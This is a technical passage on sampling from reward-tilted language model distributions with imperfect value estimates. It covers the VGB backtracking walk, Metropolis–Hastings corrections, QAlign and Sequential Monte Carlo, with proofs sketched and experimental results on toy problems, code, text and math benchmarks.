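VGB is therefore a random walk that picks an edge in proportion to its weight. Write f(v) for the total weight of the edges at a node v, and F for the sum of f(v) over all nodes. The stationary distribution is μ(v) = f(v)/F, because the probability of being at v and then moving to a neighbour w is

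(f(v)/F) · f(v, w)/(2f(v)) = f(v, w)/(2F),

and this is also the probability of being at w and then moving to v. The flows along each edge cancel, so μ does not change from one move to the next.

A leaf has only one edge, so μ(y) = π_ref(y) · V̂(y)/F. If V̂ equals the true tilt on finished responses, μ is exactly proportional to the target π* on the leaves. The scores of unfinished responses affect how much time the walk spends at inner nodes and how fast it converges, but they cancel in the ratio of μ between two finished responses.

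### A tree of depth two

In the three-letter problem with H = 2, the true value is 2/3 after a or b and 1 for each of the strings aa, ab, ba and bb. Suppose V̂ is exact everywhere except at a, where it is 4/3, twice the true value. Multiplied by 9, the edge weights are 4 from the root to a, 2 from the root to b, and 1 from a or b to each successful string. Edges to strings containing c have weight 0, so the walk never uses them.

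Here is one possible run, leaving out the pauses. The walk starts at the root and moves to a with probability 2/3. The edges at a have weights 4, 1 and 1, so it returns to the root with probability 2/3. It then moves to b with probability 1/3. The edges at b have weights 2, 1 and 1, so it continues to ba with probability 1/4. From ba it can only go back to b.

The inflated score makes the walk move to *a* too often, but also back up from *a* too often. In the long run, the walk spends 30 percent of its time at the root, 30 percent at *a*, 20 percent at *b* and 5 percent at each of the four successful strings. When the walk is at a leaf, all four strings are equally likely, as the target requires. With the same scores, two thirds of the strings returned by step-by-step sampling start with *a*.

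### Counting and sampling

Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced this walk in 1989 for a uniform base policy and a yes-or-no tilt. They used it to show that anyone who can count solutions approximately can sample them almost uniformly.

Suppose a logical formula has H true-or-false variables and one wants a random assignment that satisfies it. A sampler can draw one easily if it has exact counts of the satisfying assignments. It sets the first variable to true with probability equal to the share of satisfying assignments in which that variable is true, then does the same for each later variable, counting only assignments that agree with the choices so far. After h variables are set, the count is V* times 2^{H−h}, so exact counts can be computed from exact values and vice versa.

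Setting the variables one at a time using approximate counts compounds the errors, as step-by-step sampling does. Sinclair and Jerrum's walk can also unset variables, and it produces samples as close to uniform as desired even when the counts are wrong by up to a polynomial factor in H. Rohatgi and colleagues extend the walk to any base policy and any tilt, and analyse scores that are accurate only on average.

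### How long the walk takes

With exact values, the walk is equally likely to go up or down, because the upward weight is V*(y_{1:h}) and the downward weights add up to the average of V* one step later, which is also V*(y_{1:h}). Apart from pauses, each move changes the depth by one, and the walk takes H² moves on average to reach depth H for the first time, or 10,000 for a response of 100 tokens.

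Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the cost stays close to this when the scores are wrong. They assume that V̂ equals the true tilt on finished responses and has global value error at most ε_V at all other prefixes. After a number of moves of order

H² · (1 + ε_V)⁴ · log(1/δ),

up to further logarithmic factors, the walk is at a leaf with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε_V)H). Given that it is at a leaf, its distribution is within total variation distance δ of π*. Since most runs end at an unfinished response, the algorithm needs on the order of H runs, which brings the total to about H³ moves. Longer pauses at the leaves, a change that Thomas Hayes and Sinclair proposed in 2010, reduce the total to about H². Whether another algorithm could do better than H² is a separate question.

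For a constant ε_V, the computation increases by a constant factor. When scores are delayed by one step, V̂ is off by at most a factor of 1.86, so (1 + ε_V)⁴ is about 12. Such scores have no effect on step-by-step sampling, but VGB can use them to get as close to the target as desired if it can also query the true tilt of finished responses.

But the constants in the proof are large. For H = 100, ε_V = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, they give on the order of 10 million moves per run. Each move also requires a score for every possible next token. With a large vocabulary, VGB can use rejection sampling instead, which takes about C_act draws per move, but this requires rough estimates of C_act and ε_V in advance.

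### Why the errors do not multiply

The proof uses conductance to measure how easily the walk could get trapped in a set of nodes. The conductance of a set is the probability that the walk leaves it on the next move, given that the walk is in the set and follows the stationary distribution. Let Φ be the lowest conductance of any set with at most half of the stationary probability. A general theorem implies that a walk of this kind gets close to its stationary distribution in about 1/Φ² moves, up to a logarithmic factor.

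On a tree, it is enough to consider a node v and everything below it, because the only way out is the edge from v to its parent. This exit edge has weight π_ref(v) · V̂(v). If all values were exact, the edges at each level below v would have total weight π_ref(v) · V*(v), the same as the exit edge. With at most H levels, the exit edge would then have at least 1/H of the total edge weight.

Replacing V* with V̂ can lower the weight of the exit by a factor of at most 1 + ε_V and raise the weight below it by at most the same factor. After a factor of 2 for the pauses and another because each edge has two ends, this gives

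Φ ≥ 1/(4(1 + ε_V)²H).

Squaring gives the H² and the fourth power in the theorem. The error enters twice, however deep the tree is.

A constant Bellman error gives no such protection. In the hidden-branch problem with H = 1,000, the edge into the secret branch has about 4 · 10^18 times less weight than it would with exact values, so the walk would almost never cross it.

### When the final reward is also an estimate

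If V̂ is inexact on finished responses, the walk's long-run probabilities for those responses are proportional to π_ref · V̂ instead of π_ref · τ. More moves cannot remove this error, because the algorithm has no access to the true tilt τ. But the error does not grow with the length of the response. If V̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε of τ on every finished response, the walk's long-run probability for each one is within a factor of (1 + ε)² of the target's.

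In the three-letter problem where V̂ is 10 percent too high after every a, only the score for the last letter affects the long-run output, so the total variation distance from the target stays at 0.024 for strings of any length.

Scores that are accurate only on average over the target's prefixes are harder to correct, because a few branches may have very wrong scores. The walk may stay in those branches too long or rarely find them, so it may not settle quickly. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore use a weaker property called local stationarity. At a randomly chosen time, the probabilities of neighbouring nodes are mostly in nearly the right ratio, even if a whole branch has far too much or too little probability. Because this property holds at a random time, the algorithm returns the node the walk occupied at such a time instead of its final node.

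This gives the weaker guarantee mentioned earlier, that the algorithm undersamples typical target responses by at most a factor proportional to H. It takes on the order of H⁵ · (1 + ε_V)⁶/δ⁴ moves, up to logarithmic factors. For H = 100 and δ = 0.1, H⁵/δ⁴ alone is 10^14, so the bound is polynomial but too large to be a practical budget. Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to optimise the exponents, and prove this result only for vocabularies small enough to enumerate.

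This guarantee is enough for finding good responses, although it does not bound the regularised regret. With a yes-or-no reward that the algorithm can check, best-of-N over VGB's outputs almost matches the expected reward of π* when N is a sufficiently large multiple of H.

### Experiments on short strings

The version of VGB in the experiments stops at the first leaf it reaches, which takes fewer moves but loses the exactness that the theorem guarantees. In the depth-two example, this version returns a string starting with "a" 57 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for step-by-step sampling and 50 percent for the target. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can bias the output.

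The first test of VGB used the three-letter problem with string lengths H from 5 to 10. A separate small network for each prefix length learned the values from 500, 1,000 or 10,000 rollouts, and both samplers used the true reward for finished strings. In each of ten repetitions, 10 · 2^H strings were drawn from each sampler to measure the KL divergence of the results from the uniform target. VGB had the lower divergence, and its advantage grew with H. The number of moves grew roughly as H² when the networks had enough training data, but could grow considerably faster otherwise.

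The next test used the task with blocks of bits, where the networks learn to recognise a failed block before they learn to predict the failure. Until they can predict it, step-by-step sampling gets each block right only half the time, so it completes ten blocks without a mistake about once in 1,000 attempts. It has to restart after every failure, whereas VGB can delete a few bits and repair only the failed block.

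Rohatgi and colleagues used blocks of four and five bits and strings of 32 to 50 bits, and gave each sampler up to a minute per response. After the earliest stages of training, VGB found successful strings in less time than step-by-step sampling, and the gap was larger for longer strings. VGB was faster even though the theorem does not cover this task, because V̂ can be positive where the true value is zero.

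### Experiments on brackets

For a test with a language model, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small transformer on balanced strings of 32 brackets, 80 percent of them square and 20 percent round. They had it complete a prefix of 16 round brackets, which is unlike most of its training data, and it succeeded only 2.8 percent of the time. They trained a value network on 10,000 of its completions, and used each method to produce 3,000 responses without access to the true reward.

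Two of the comparison methods draw several candidate blocks of tokens at a time. Block best-of-N keeps the block with the highest score, and block rejection sampling picks one with probability proportional to its score. The table shows one of the many settings tested for each method.

| Method | Steps per response | Correct (%) | Distinct correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 17 | 2.8 | 43 |
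| Step-by-step sampling | 17 | 58.0 | 132 |
| Block rejection sampling, 32 blocks of 8 | 544 | 69.3 | 132 |
| Block best-of-N, 8 blocks of 1 | 136 | 97.5 | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2 | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4 | 120 |

Block best-of-N was slightly more accurate than VGB with a third of the computation, but it kept returning the same few responses. No setting of either block method matched VGB on both accuracy and diversity. With exact values, VGB would have needed 17², or 289, moves on average, so the errors in V̂ increased the number of moves by only about a third.

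VGB's accuracy advantage matters most when nobody can check the finished response. With a checker, one could repeat step-by-step sampling until it succeeded, which would take only about 29 steps on average. The remaining reason to use VGB would then be its more accurate distribution.

Rohatgi and colleagues tested this on 12 unusual prefixes, with the true reward available at the end. They measured error by comparing the positions of opening brackets in each method's outputs with those in correct responses from the base policy. After full training, VGB had the smaller error on all 12 prefixes, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.39 for step-by-step sampling. VGB took an average of 416 steps per response, compared with 604 for rejection sampling from the base policy, which has no distributional error. VGB therefore used about a third fewer steps than rejection sampling but had some bias, and it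 took more steps on two of the prefixes.

Momentum, another idea from Hayes and Sinclair, makes the walk more likely to continue in its current direction. Adding it cut the number of steps by a factor of five in the first bracket experiment. But in the second, the walk with momentum had about the same distributional error as step-by-step sampling, so it lost the main benefit of backtracking.

### Experiments on code and text

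VGB cannot score every possible next token in a vocabulary of around 150,000, so in the experiments it chose at each move among the parent and 32 candidates drawn from the base policy. In one task, the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a short Python function that appends an item to a list. Rohatgi and colleagues compared 1,000 valid test cases from each method with valid ones from the base policy, repeating this with several random seeds.

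VGB came closer to the right distribution of list lengths, with an error of 69.8 (standard error 8.0) compared with 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for step-by-step sampling. Step-by-step sampling did slightly better on the types of object in the lists, and VGB produced slightly more distinct lists (37.4 percent compared with 37.0), but both differences were within the margin of error. VGB was more accurate than step-by-step sampling when the value network received the average of the model's internal activations over all the tokens written so far, but not when it received only the activations for the last token.

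Backtracking can help even when the value estimate V̂ doesn't come from a trained network. For the task of writing a sentence without the letter e, Rohatgi and colleagues set V̂(y_{1:h}) to α^{H−h} if the text so far obeys the rule and to 0 otherwise, where α is a guess at how often a single token obeys the rule. If the allowed next tokens have total probability q, VGB deletes the last token with probability α/(α + q), ignoring steps where it stays put. With α = 0.3, this probability is 25 percent when q is 0.9 and 75 percent when q is 0.1. VGB therefore tends to back out of a word whose natural ending contains an e, whereas locally constrained decoding has to continue with a misspelling.

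For α from 0.1 to 0.5, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those from locally constrained decoding. A larger Qwen model also assigned VGB's sentences higher probability, and this advantage grew with the length of the text.

### Correcting complete responses

An algorithm can generate a complete response with the imperfect scores and then accept or reject it, instead of revising it token by token. This is the Metropolis–Hastings method that Karan and Du used for power sampling. Zhu and Lu apply it to step-by-step sampling in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*. They prove that if the Bellman error is of order 1/H, the number of corrections needed grows only with log(1/δ), where δ is the desired total variation distance.

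A short calculation shows why such a small Bellman error is enough when each proposal is a fresh response from the step-by-step sampler. Let V̄(y_{1:h}) be the average of V̂ one step after y_{1:h}, and let V̂ equal the true tilt on finished responses. The sampler multiplies the base probability of each token by V̂(y_{1:h})/V̄(y_{1:h−1}). When one divides the target probability by the sampler's probability π̂(y), most of the scores can be paired up:

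π*(y)/π̂(y) = constant · [V̄(y_1)/V̂(y_1)] · [V̄(y_{1:2})/V̂(y_{1:2})] · … · [V̄(y_{1:H−1})/V̂(y_{1:H−1})].

The Bellman error keeps each bracket within a factor of 1 + ε_B of 1. With ε_B = 1/H, the whole ratio varies by a factor of less than e², or about 7.4, between any two responses. The method moves from y to a proposal y′ with probability

min(1, [π*(y′)/π̂(y′)]/[π*(y)/π̂(y)]),

and its distance from the target shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − 1/7.4 with each proposal. About 32 proposals are enough for a distance of 0.01.

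Zhu and Lu give a total complexity of order L · H³ for their method, up to logarithmic factors, where L is the largest factor by which V̂ can change in one step. They list the same order for VGB under the same assumptions. Their method does not require advance knowledge of L or the Bellman error, while VGB does when it uses rejection sampling to choose its moves.

With a constant global error, correcting only complete responses can become impractical. In the three-letter problem with a 10 percent bonus for every a, the step-by-step sampler produces at least half of the target's responses 85,000 times too rarely at H = 10,000, and 7 billion times too rarely at H = 20,000. An accept-or-reject rule can return only responses that the sampler has proposed, so the number of proposals it needs grows exponentially with H. The computation VGB needs grows only polynomially in this problem, because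 VGB can correct the choice of a letter without discarding the rest of the string.

### Redrawing the end of a response

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, use Metropolis–Hastings without any scores for partial responses. Their method, QAlign, starts with a complete response y from the base policy and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a position in y uniformly at random.
2. Keep everything before that position and let the base policy write a new ending, which gives y′.
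3. Replace y with y′ with probability min(1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) · |y|/|y′|), where |y| is the length of y.

The base policy's probabilities cancel in the last step because they occur once in the target and once in the probability of proposing the new ending. QAlign therefore works with any model that can continue a text, even if its owner reveals neither its weights nor its token probabilities. The ratio of lengths corrects for a given position being less likely to be chosen in a longer response.

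The distribution of y converges to the tilted distribution as the number of steps grows, but Faria and Smith give no bound on how many steps this takes. With a yes-or-no reward and rare successes, all failures score the same, so the reward can't guide the chain until it reaches a success by chance, whereas a graded reward can guide it sooner.

QAlign was tested on TÜLU3-8B-SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using a general reward model trained on preference data. The benchmarks were MATH500, GSM8K, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MMLU-Redux (a revised set of academic questions) and IFEval (detailed instructions). Each method generated 1,024 responses per question. QAlign then took a majority vote over the responses in its chain or, for the open-ended answers in IFEval, returned the response that shared the most wording with the others. The table gives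 accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Vote weighted by exp(r/β) | QAlign | Majority vote, DPO-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
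| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

The weighted vote is the most informative comparison because it uses the same reward model as QAlign and approximates the same target distribution by importance sampling. QAlign beat it on all five benchmarks, by 0.3 to 25.9 points. Best-of-N is a less direct comparison because it returns a single response, while QAlign takes a vote. QAlign had a higher average than a version of the model trained with DPO, mostly because of a large lead on TruthfulQA, but did better on only two of the five benchmarks.

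In a separate test, Faria and Smith trained a reward model for school mathematics and used it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On GSM8K, best-of-N was ahead of QAlign at first, but its error rate eventually rose as the number of responses increased, while QAlign's kept falling. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers and wording of such problems, the reward model was less reliable, and QAlign needed a lot of computation just to match an unweighted majority vote.

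Like Inference-Time Pessimism, QAlign is stable because its target stays fixed as computation grows. But that target uses the estimated reward, so it can still favour overrated responses. The benchmarks measure the accuracy of a vote, not the distance from π*, so they do not show how close the chain came to its target.

Each step of QAlign redraws about half of a response on average, so a chain of steps generates about half as many tokens as the same number of independent responses. But the steps have to run one after another, so a chain of 1,024 steps takes far longer than generating 1,024 independent responses in parallel.

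## Can many partial responses run in parallel correct inaccurate scores?

VGB can undo a bad token, but its moves have to run one after another. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) grows N partial responses in parallel. After each step, it tends to copy the responses whose scores have risen most and drop those whose scores have fallen, so a bad choice is removed along with the response that contains it. Researchers call the partial responses particles because SMC grew out of the particle filter, which Neil Gordon, David Salmond and Adrian Smith described in 1993.

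### One round with four particles

SMC starts with N copies of the empty response and takes them through H rounds. Round h has three steps:

1. Extend every particle by one token drawn from the base policy.
2. Give each particle the weight V̂(y_{1:h})/V̂(y_{1:h−1}), the factor by which the new token changed its score.
3. Draw N particles from this weighted set, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and pass them to the next round.

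In the last round it draws a single particle, which is the output.

In the three-letter problem with H = 10, suppose V̂ is twice the true value for every unfinished prefix that ends in a, and exact for all others. The third round might go as follows.

| Particle | New letter | Weight | Chance per draw | Average number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ba | b | 0.75 | 1/7 | 0.57 |
| ab | a | 3 | 4/7 | 2.29 |
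| bb | b | 1.5 | 2/7 | 1.14 |
| aa | c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With exact scores, appending a or b would always give a weight of 1.5. The weight of aba is 3, twice that value, because V̂ is too high for aba. The weight of bab is 0.75, half that value, because V̂ was too high for ba but is not too high for bab. The string aac cannot succeed, so it drops out.

The new set will usually contain too many copies of aba, but later weights counteract the error. If a copy continues with b, its next weight is 0.75, and the two weights multiply to 2.25, as they would with exact scores. In general, the weights along a response multiply to its final score divided by the score of the empty response, because every score in between cancels. If V̂ equals the true tilt on finished responses, the output therefore converges to π* as N grows, provided that V̂ never gives a score of zero to the prefix of a response that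 π* can produce. Wang, Wang and Cai (2026), in *LatticeSMC*, use the same cancellation to steer generators of music and dance. They note that a poor score for an unfinished sequence adds variance but leaves the target unchanged.

Resampling itself causes errors when there are few particles. A dropped particle cannot return, even if later scores would have corrected V̂'s underestimate of it, and the remaining particles share more and more of their text. Many implementations resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold such as N/2, and otherwise carry the weights over to the next round. In the example, the effective sample size is 2.3, above the threshold of 2, so this rule would keep all four particles for now.

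The shared text also limits how many good responses a run gives. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measured the variety of four-word sequences among the final particles under a strong tilt (β = 0.1) and found that SMC raised the reward only by reducing diversity. A run reliably gave only one good response, or a few at best, so the comparison counted one output per run. By that count, a user who wants ten independent responses needs ten runs.

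### How many particles are enough

In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues bound the error for a finite N. Let π*_h be the distribution of the first h tokens under the target, and let P_h be the estimated version, proportional to π_ref(y_{1:h}) · V̂(y_{1:h}). Assume that V̂ is exact on finished responses and that χ²(π*_h ‖ P_h) is at most C_χ² at every length. The output distribution π_SMC then satisfies

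TV(π_SMC, π*) ≤ √(H² · C_act · (C_χ² + 1)/N).

Each round adds a random error of order 1/√N, and the proof adds up H of these errors, so N has to grow with H² to keep the total fixed. C_act appears because the new tokens come from the base policy. If the target always picks a token that the base policy picks half the time, about half of the extensions are wasted. C_χ² measures how badly errors in the scores distort the resampling. For example, it is 1 if P_h produces every prefix the target can produce exactly half as often as the target does.

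For H = 100, C_act = 2, C_χ² = 1 and an error of 0.1, the theorem's guarantee requires four million particles. The experiments in the same paper mostly used 32. With 32 particles and the same constants, the bound on the distance is 35, which is uninformative because the distance cannot exceed 1.

The theorem's results are more encouraging for inaccurate scores. When V̂ is 10 percent too high after every a in the three-letter problem, C_χ² is only 0.002, however long the string is. When scores arrive one token late, step-by-step sampling does no better than the base policy, but C_χ² is 0.21 in the example with zeros and ones. SMC can use these late scores because a bad token lowers the particle's weight one round later, when resampling can still remove the particle.

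C_χ² depends on the two averages that Rohatgi and colleagues bound. Golowich, Chen and colleagues show that

χ²(π*_h ‖ P_h) = E_{π*}[V̂/V*] · E_{π*}[V*/V̂] − 1,

where both ratios are taken at the first h tokens. When both averages are bounded, VGB has a guarantee only against severe undersampling, while SMC gets close to π* in total variation. The comparison slightly favours SMC, whose theorem assumes exact scores for finished responses.

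### Why the errors only add up

The proof follows the algorithm's implicit estimate of Z. Let Ŵ be the score of the empty response multiplied by the average weight in every round. For each finished response y, let ν(y) be its share of the final weights. Golowich, Chen and colleagues prove that

E[Ŵ · ν(y)] = Z · π*(y).

If Ŵ always equalled Z, the output would follow π* exactly. Since it fluctuates, the total variation distance is at most E|Ŵ − Z|/(2Z).

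To bound the fluctuation, the proof multiplies the running estimate after each round by the weighted average of V*/V̂ over the current particles. This product starts at Z, ends at Ŵ, and is a martingale, meaning that its expected change in each round is zero. The expected size of the change in one round is at most Z · √(C_act · (C_χ² + 1)/N), and summing over H rounds gives the theorem. Because of the 2 in the denominator, the argument gives half the published bound, which would reduce the number of particles needed from four million to one million.

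Most earlier proofs bound the variance of the running estimate, which can greatly overestimate how many particles are needed. Suppose the true value is 1 everywhere and the base policy starts with a rare letter with probability 2^{−H/2}. After that letter, V̂ doubles at each step until the middle of the response, then halves at each step until it returns to 1. At H = 100, V̂ on this branch is too large by a factor of 2^50 halfway through, and the variance is of order 2^50/N. But C_χ² is at most 2, because the target rarely produces responses that start with that letter. By the theorem, six million particles are enough for an error of 0.1.

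### Rare large errors and restarts

A χ²-divergence can be infinite because of prefixes that the target almost never visits. A second version of the theorem treats them as a small probability of failure. For any M ≥ 1, let q_h(M) be the probability that a prefix y_{1:h} from the target has π*_h/P_h ≥ M. Then

TV(π_SMC, π*) ≤ H · √(M · C_act/N) + q_1(M) + … + q_{H−1}(M).

Suppose V̂ is nearly zero on one in 10,000 target prefixes at each length, and π*_h/P_h is below 2 on all others. With H = 100 and M = 2, these failures add about 0.01 to the error. Reducing the first term to 0.09 requires about five million particles if C_act = 2. Adding more particles does not reduce the 0.01 unless M also increases. Because the failures add up over all lengths, a failure rate of one percent at each length would make the bound useless.

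If V̂ has a global value error of at most ε_V, restarts improve the dependence on accuracy. The algorithm returns its output with probability

min(1, Ŵ/(2(1 + ε_V) · V̂(∅))),

where V̂(∅) is the score of the empty response, and otherwise it starts again. Runs with a large Ŵ are therefore more likely to count, and the identity for E[Ŵ · ν(y)] shows that this removes the bias, except in the rare runs where the probability reaches 1. An error of δ then takes on the order of

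H · (1 + ε_V)⁴ · C_act² · log((1 + ε_V)H/δ)

particles per run and (1 + ε_V)² · log(1/δ) runs. For H = 100, ε_V = 0.1, C_act = 2 and δ = 0.01, the particle count is about 5,500 times an unspecified constant, whereas the first theorem asks for 242 million. The total work is of order H², as it is for VGB, but a computer with enough parallel capacity can finish a run in H rounds.

### A bound based on the Bellman error

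Zhu and Lu had already proved a particle bound under stronger conditions. They assume that V̂ changes by at most a factor L in either direction at every step and has a Bellman error of at most ε_B at every prefix. For an error of δ, it is then enough to have

N ≥ L⁶ · H · (1 + ε_B)^{6(H−1)}/(2δ).

When ε_B is of order 1/H, the number of particles given by this formula grows in proportion to H and 1/δ, whereas the bound of Golowich, Chen and colleagues grows with their squares. With L = 2, H = 100 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 32,000 particles for consistent scores and about 12 million for ε_B = 0.01. But at a fixed ε_B of 0.05, the number grows by a third with every extra token. Some exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, but the formula can be far too pessimistic. In the example with the rare first letter, it gives more than 10^180 particles.

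The limit on L also rules out sharp falls in the score, whereas C_act limits only how far the true value can rise in one step. A good V̂ for a yes-or-no reward should fall sharply when a response makes a fatal mistake, and in the three-letter problem it falls to zero.

### Interference between particles

Even with exact scores, plain SMC does not sample exactly from the target. Golowich, Chen and colleagues show this with a uniform base policy over strings of zeros and ones and a tilt that doubles with every 1. Under the target, each digit is 1 with probability 2/3. In each round of SMC, a particle whose new digit is 1 gets twice the weight of one whose new digit is 0. If A of the N particles draw a 1, together they receive a share 2A/(N + A) of the weight. This share averages about 0.15/N below 2/3, because a round with many 1s divides the weight among more particles.

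Each output digit independently has this slightly wrong probability, so the deviation accumulates over the string. For 32 particles, a normal approximation gives a total variation distance of 0.04 at H = 100 and 0.38 at H = 10,000. SMC therefore needs on the order of √H particles for this problem. When V̂ = V*, step-by-step sampling is exact with a single particle.

The same calculation shows how loose the upper bound can be. At H = 10,000, about 250 particles bring the distance down to 0.05, while the general theorem guarantees that distance only with about 53 billion. Golowich, Chen and colleagues leave the correct dependence on H and N open.

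They remove the interference by combining SMC with rejection sampling. To fill each of the N places in the next set, the modified algorithm picks a current particle uniformly at random, extends it by one token from the base policy, and accepts the result with probability

V̂(y_{1:h})/(η · V̂(y_{1:h−1})),

where η is at least the largest factor by which V̂ can rise in one step. After a rejection, it picks a particle again. Whether it accepts an extension no longer depends on what the other particles drew. With N = 1, the method is step-by-step sampling. In general it satisfies

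TV ≤ (1/√N) · Σ_h √χ²(π*_h ‖ P_h),

and takes on the order of N · H · η operations on average. The bound is zero for exact scores. If the χ²-divergence is at most 1/H² at each length, a constant number of particles is enough for any fixed error.

In the three-letter problem, suppose scores are 10 percent too high after every *a* but exact for finished strings. For H = 100 and an error of 0.1, the guarantee for plain SMC then requires 1.5 million particles, while the guarantee with rejection requires about 2,300.

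### What no method without lookahead can do

Both versions of SMC choose which particles to keep before they see any score further along. Golowich, Chen and colleagues call such an algorithm myopic and define it by three properties:

- It keeps at most N particles at each length.
- Every particle of length h extends one of length h − 1.
- Its choices up to length h depend only on the base policy and on the scores of prefixes no longer than h.

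At the end, the algorithm returns one of its finished particles. The definition lets it use unlimited computation and read the score of every prefix up to the current length.

They prove that a constant number of particles is still not enough. Let C_act be 2 and let V̂ be within a factor of e³, or about 20, of V* everywhere and exact on finished responses. For every large enough H, a myopic algorithm with at most

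log H/(4 · log log H)

particles fails on some problem of this kind. It returns a set of responses that has at least half of the target's probability less than H^{−1/5} of the time. Its total variation distance from the target is therefore above 1/3.

The proof builds the hard problems one particle at a time. For N = 1, the target matches each digit of a secret string of zeros and ones with probability slightly above 1/2. The scores reveal each secret digit one step late, so the algorithm has to guess it and matches half of the digits on average. Over a long string, the target almost always matches clearly more than half, and the algorithm almost never does.

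The hard problem for N particles has a response made of many blocks. The scores reveal a block's first secret digit only at the block's end, and the steps in between contain a copy of the hard problem for N − 1 particles. At the first digit, the algorithm can blindly guess one value for all its particles or split them between both values. If it splits them, at most N − 1 particles follow each value, which is too few for the problem inside the block. It faces this choice in every block, so its failures accumulate until it almost never produces a typical response from the target.

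The hard problem for N particles has N^{4N} steps, or about 530,000 for N = 3. The theorem shows that the number of particles must grow with length, but it is not evidence of a problem at practical lengths. This lower bound is also far below the best upper bound under the same conditions, which grows roughly in proportion to H.

The limit applies to the number of particles, not the number of prefixes an algorithm visits over time. Golowich, Chen and colleagues prove that the prefixes VGB visits between returns to the start have the same distribution as the particles in a variant of SMC that gives each particle a random number of children. VGB explores this population one branch at a time, and the population can be much larger than N.

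### A test where the true values are known

The theory is hard to test on most language tasks because nobody can compute V*. Golowich, Chen and colleagues therefore test it with one model and two prompts. The base policy is the model's output distribution given the first prompt, and the target is its distribution given the second. The tilt is the ratio of a response's target probability to its base probability. V* at any prefix is the same ratio for the text so far, which can be computed exactly from the model's probabilities.

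The experiments used the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B and 32 particles. In one experiment, the base and target prompts asked for the same short story, so that only V̂ varied. The 50 misleading value estimates came from prompts that asked for the story in a different style, such as a news article. Each estimate pushed the early tokens towards its style and became exact by the last of 64 tokens. Sampling error increased with the distance between P_h and π*_h, with a correlation of 0.81. In another experiment, V̂ was exact and the target prompt varied. The error then increased with the average KL divergence per token between the target and the base policy, a stand-in for C_act.

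Increasing N from 2 to 128 reduced the error. For the same running time, SMC was more accurate than both best-of-N and sequential importance sampling, which weights particles without resampling them.

These results support the theory's choice of quantities but do not test its formula. The χ²-divergences were too noisy to estimate reliably and apparently far larger than the number of particles, so the bound gave no guarantee. The plots use KL divergence instead. The measure of sampling error is also rough, because it compares the average log-probabilities that the model assigns to two sets of outputs under the two prompts, and different distributions can have the same averages.

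### When better sampling scores do not mean better answers

The theory is less predictive on mathematics problems. Golowich, Chen and colleagues ran SMC on MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME with a small Qwen2.5 model. The scores came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained to judge partial solutions. Each step was a block of up to 64 or 128 tokens, cut at the end of a sentence or line because the scores were unreliable in the middle of an expression. The algorithm returned the highest-scoring final particle.

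With 32 particles and 100 runs per problem, SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of MATH500 problems and on most AIME problems. Earlier papers had reported only averages, so SMC could have done worse on many problems without this showing in the results.

They then made the same reward model's scores sharper or flatter on ten MATH500 problems, and returned a random final particle instead of the best one. A larger χ²-divergence often went with higher accuracy, though it should have lowered accuracy if accuracy depended on closeness to the target.

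A value estimate can have a much larger χ²-divergence and still produce more particles that lead to the right answer. Suppose half of the target's partial solutions use method A and half use method B, and both methods always lead to the right answer. One value estimate gives A and B a quarter of the probability each and gives the other half to partial solutions that can't reach the right answer. Its χ²-divergence is 1, and a particle drawn from P_h leads to the right answer half the time. A sharper estimate gives A 99.9 percent and B 0.1 percent. Its χ²-divergence is about 249, but every particle leads to the right answer. Golowich, Chen and colleagues suspect that sharper scores have this effect, because they remove wrong partial solutions but also miss some correct ones.

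For a yes-or-no reward, closeness to π* therefore guarantees high accuracy, but a sampler can be accurate without being close. Every response from π* is correct, so a sampler within 0.1 of it in total variation is right at least 90 percent of the time. A sampler that always returns the same correct proof is always right, yet its distance from π* can be almost 1. Golowich, Chen and colleagues propose looking for a weaker measure, based only on whether an algorithm covers part of the target. Such a measure would suit mathematics problems with one final answer, but it would not detect a loss of variety. The evidence also covers only ten problems and one rescaled reward model, so it does not show how accuracy would change with scores from better training.

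### Particles that look ahead

An algorithm that completes its particles before choosing among them can fall outside the definition of a myopic method. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that arrive in pieces as the response grows. Prefix-only SMC weights a particle by the pieces received so far. Lookahead weights also include the average effect of the remaining pieces over all continuations, which makes the score V*.

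Among all functions of the prefix, the exact lookahead weight provably predicts a response's final importance weight with the smallest mean squared error. The prefix-only weight has an additional error that grows with the future reward it neglects. Estimating the future from J rollouts also adds an error, which shrinks at least as fast as 1/J. These results concern predicting weights and do not bound the distance between the output and the target.

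Their algorithm runs 16 particles with prefix-only weights and uses lookahead only when resampling duplicates a particle with a low reward. It then proposes a new last block for the copy, estimates the future of the old and new versions from two rollouts each, and accepts or rejects the new block by a Metropolis–Hastings rule. This step targets the power distribution with α = 4, multiplied by the reward. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, with the power sampler of Ji and colleagues for comparison.

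| Model and benchmark | Power sampling, no reward | Prefix-only SMC | SMC with lookahead | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 |
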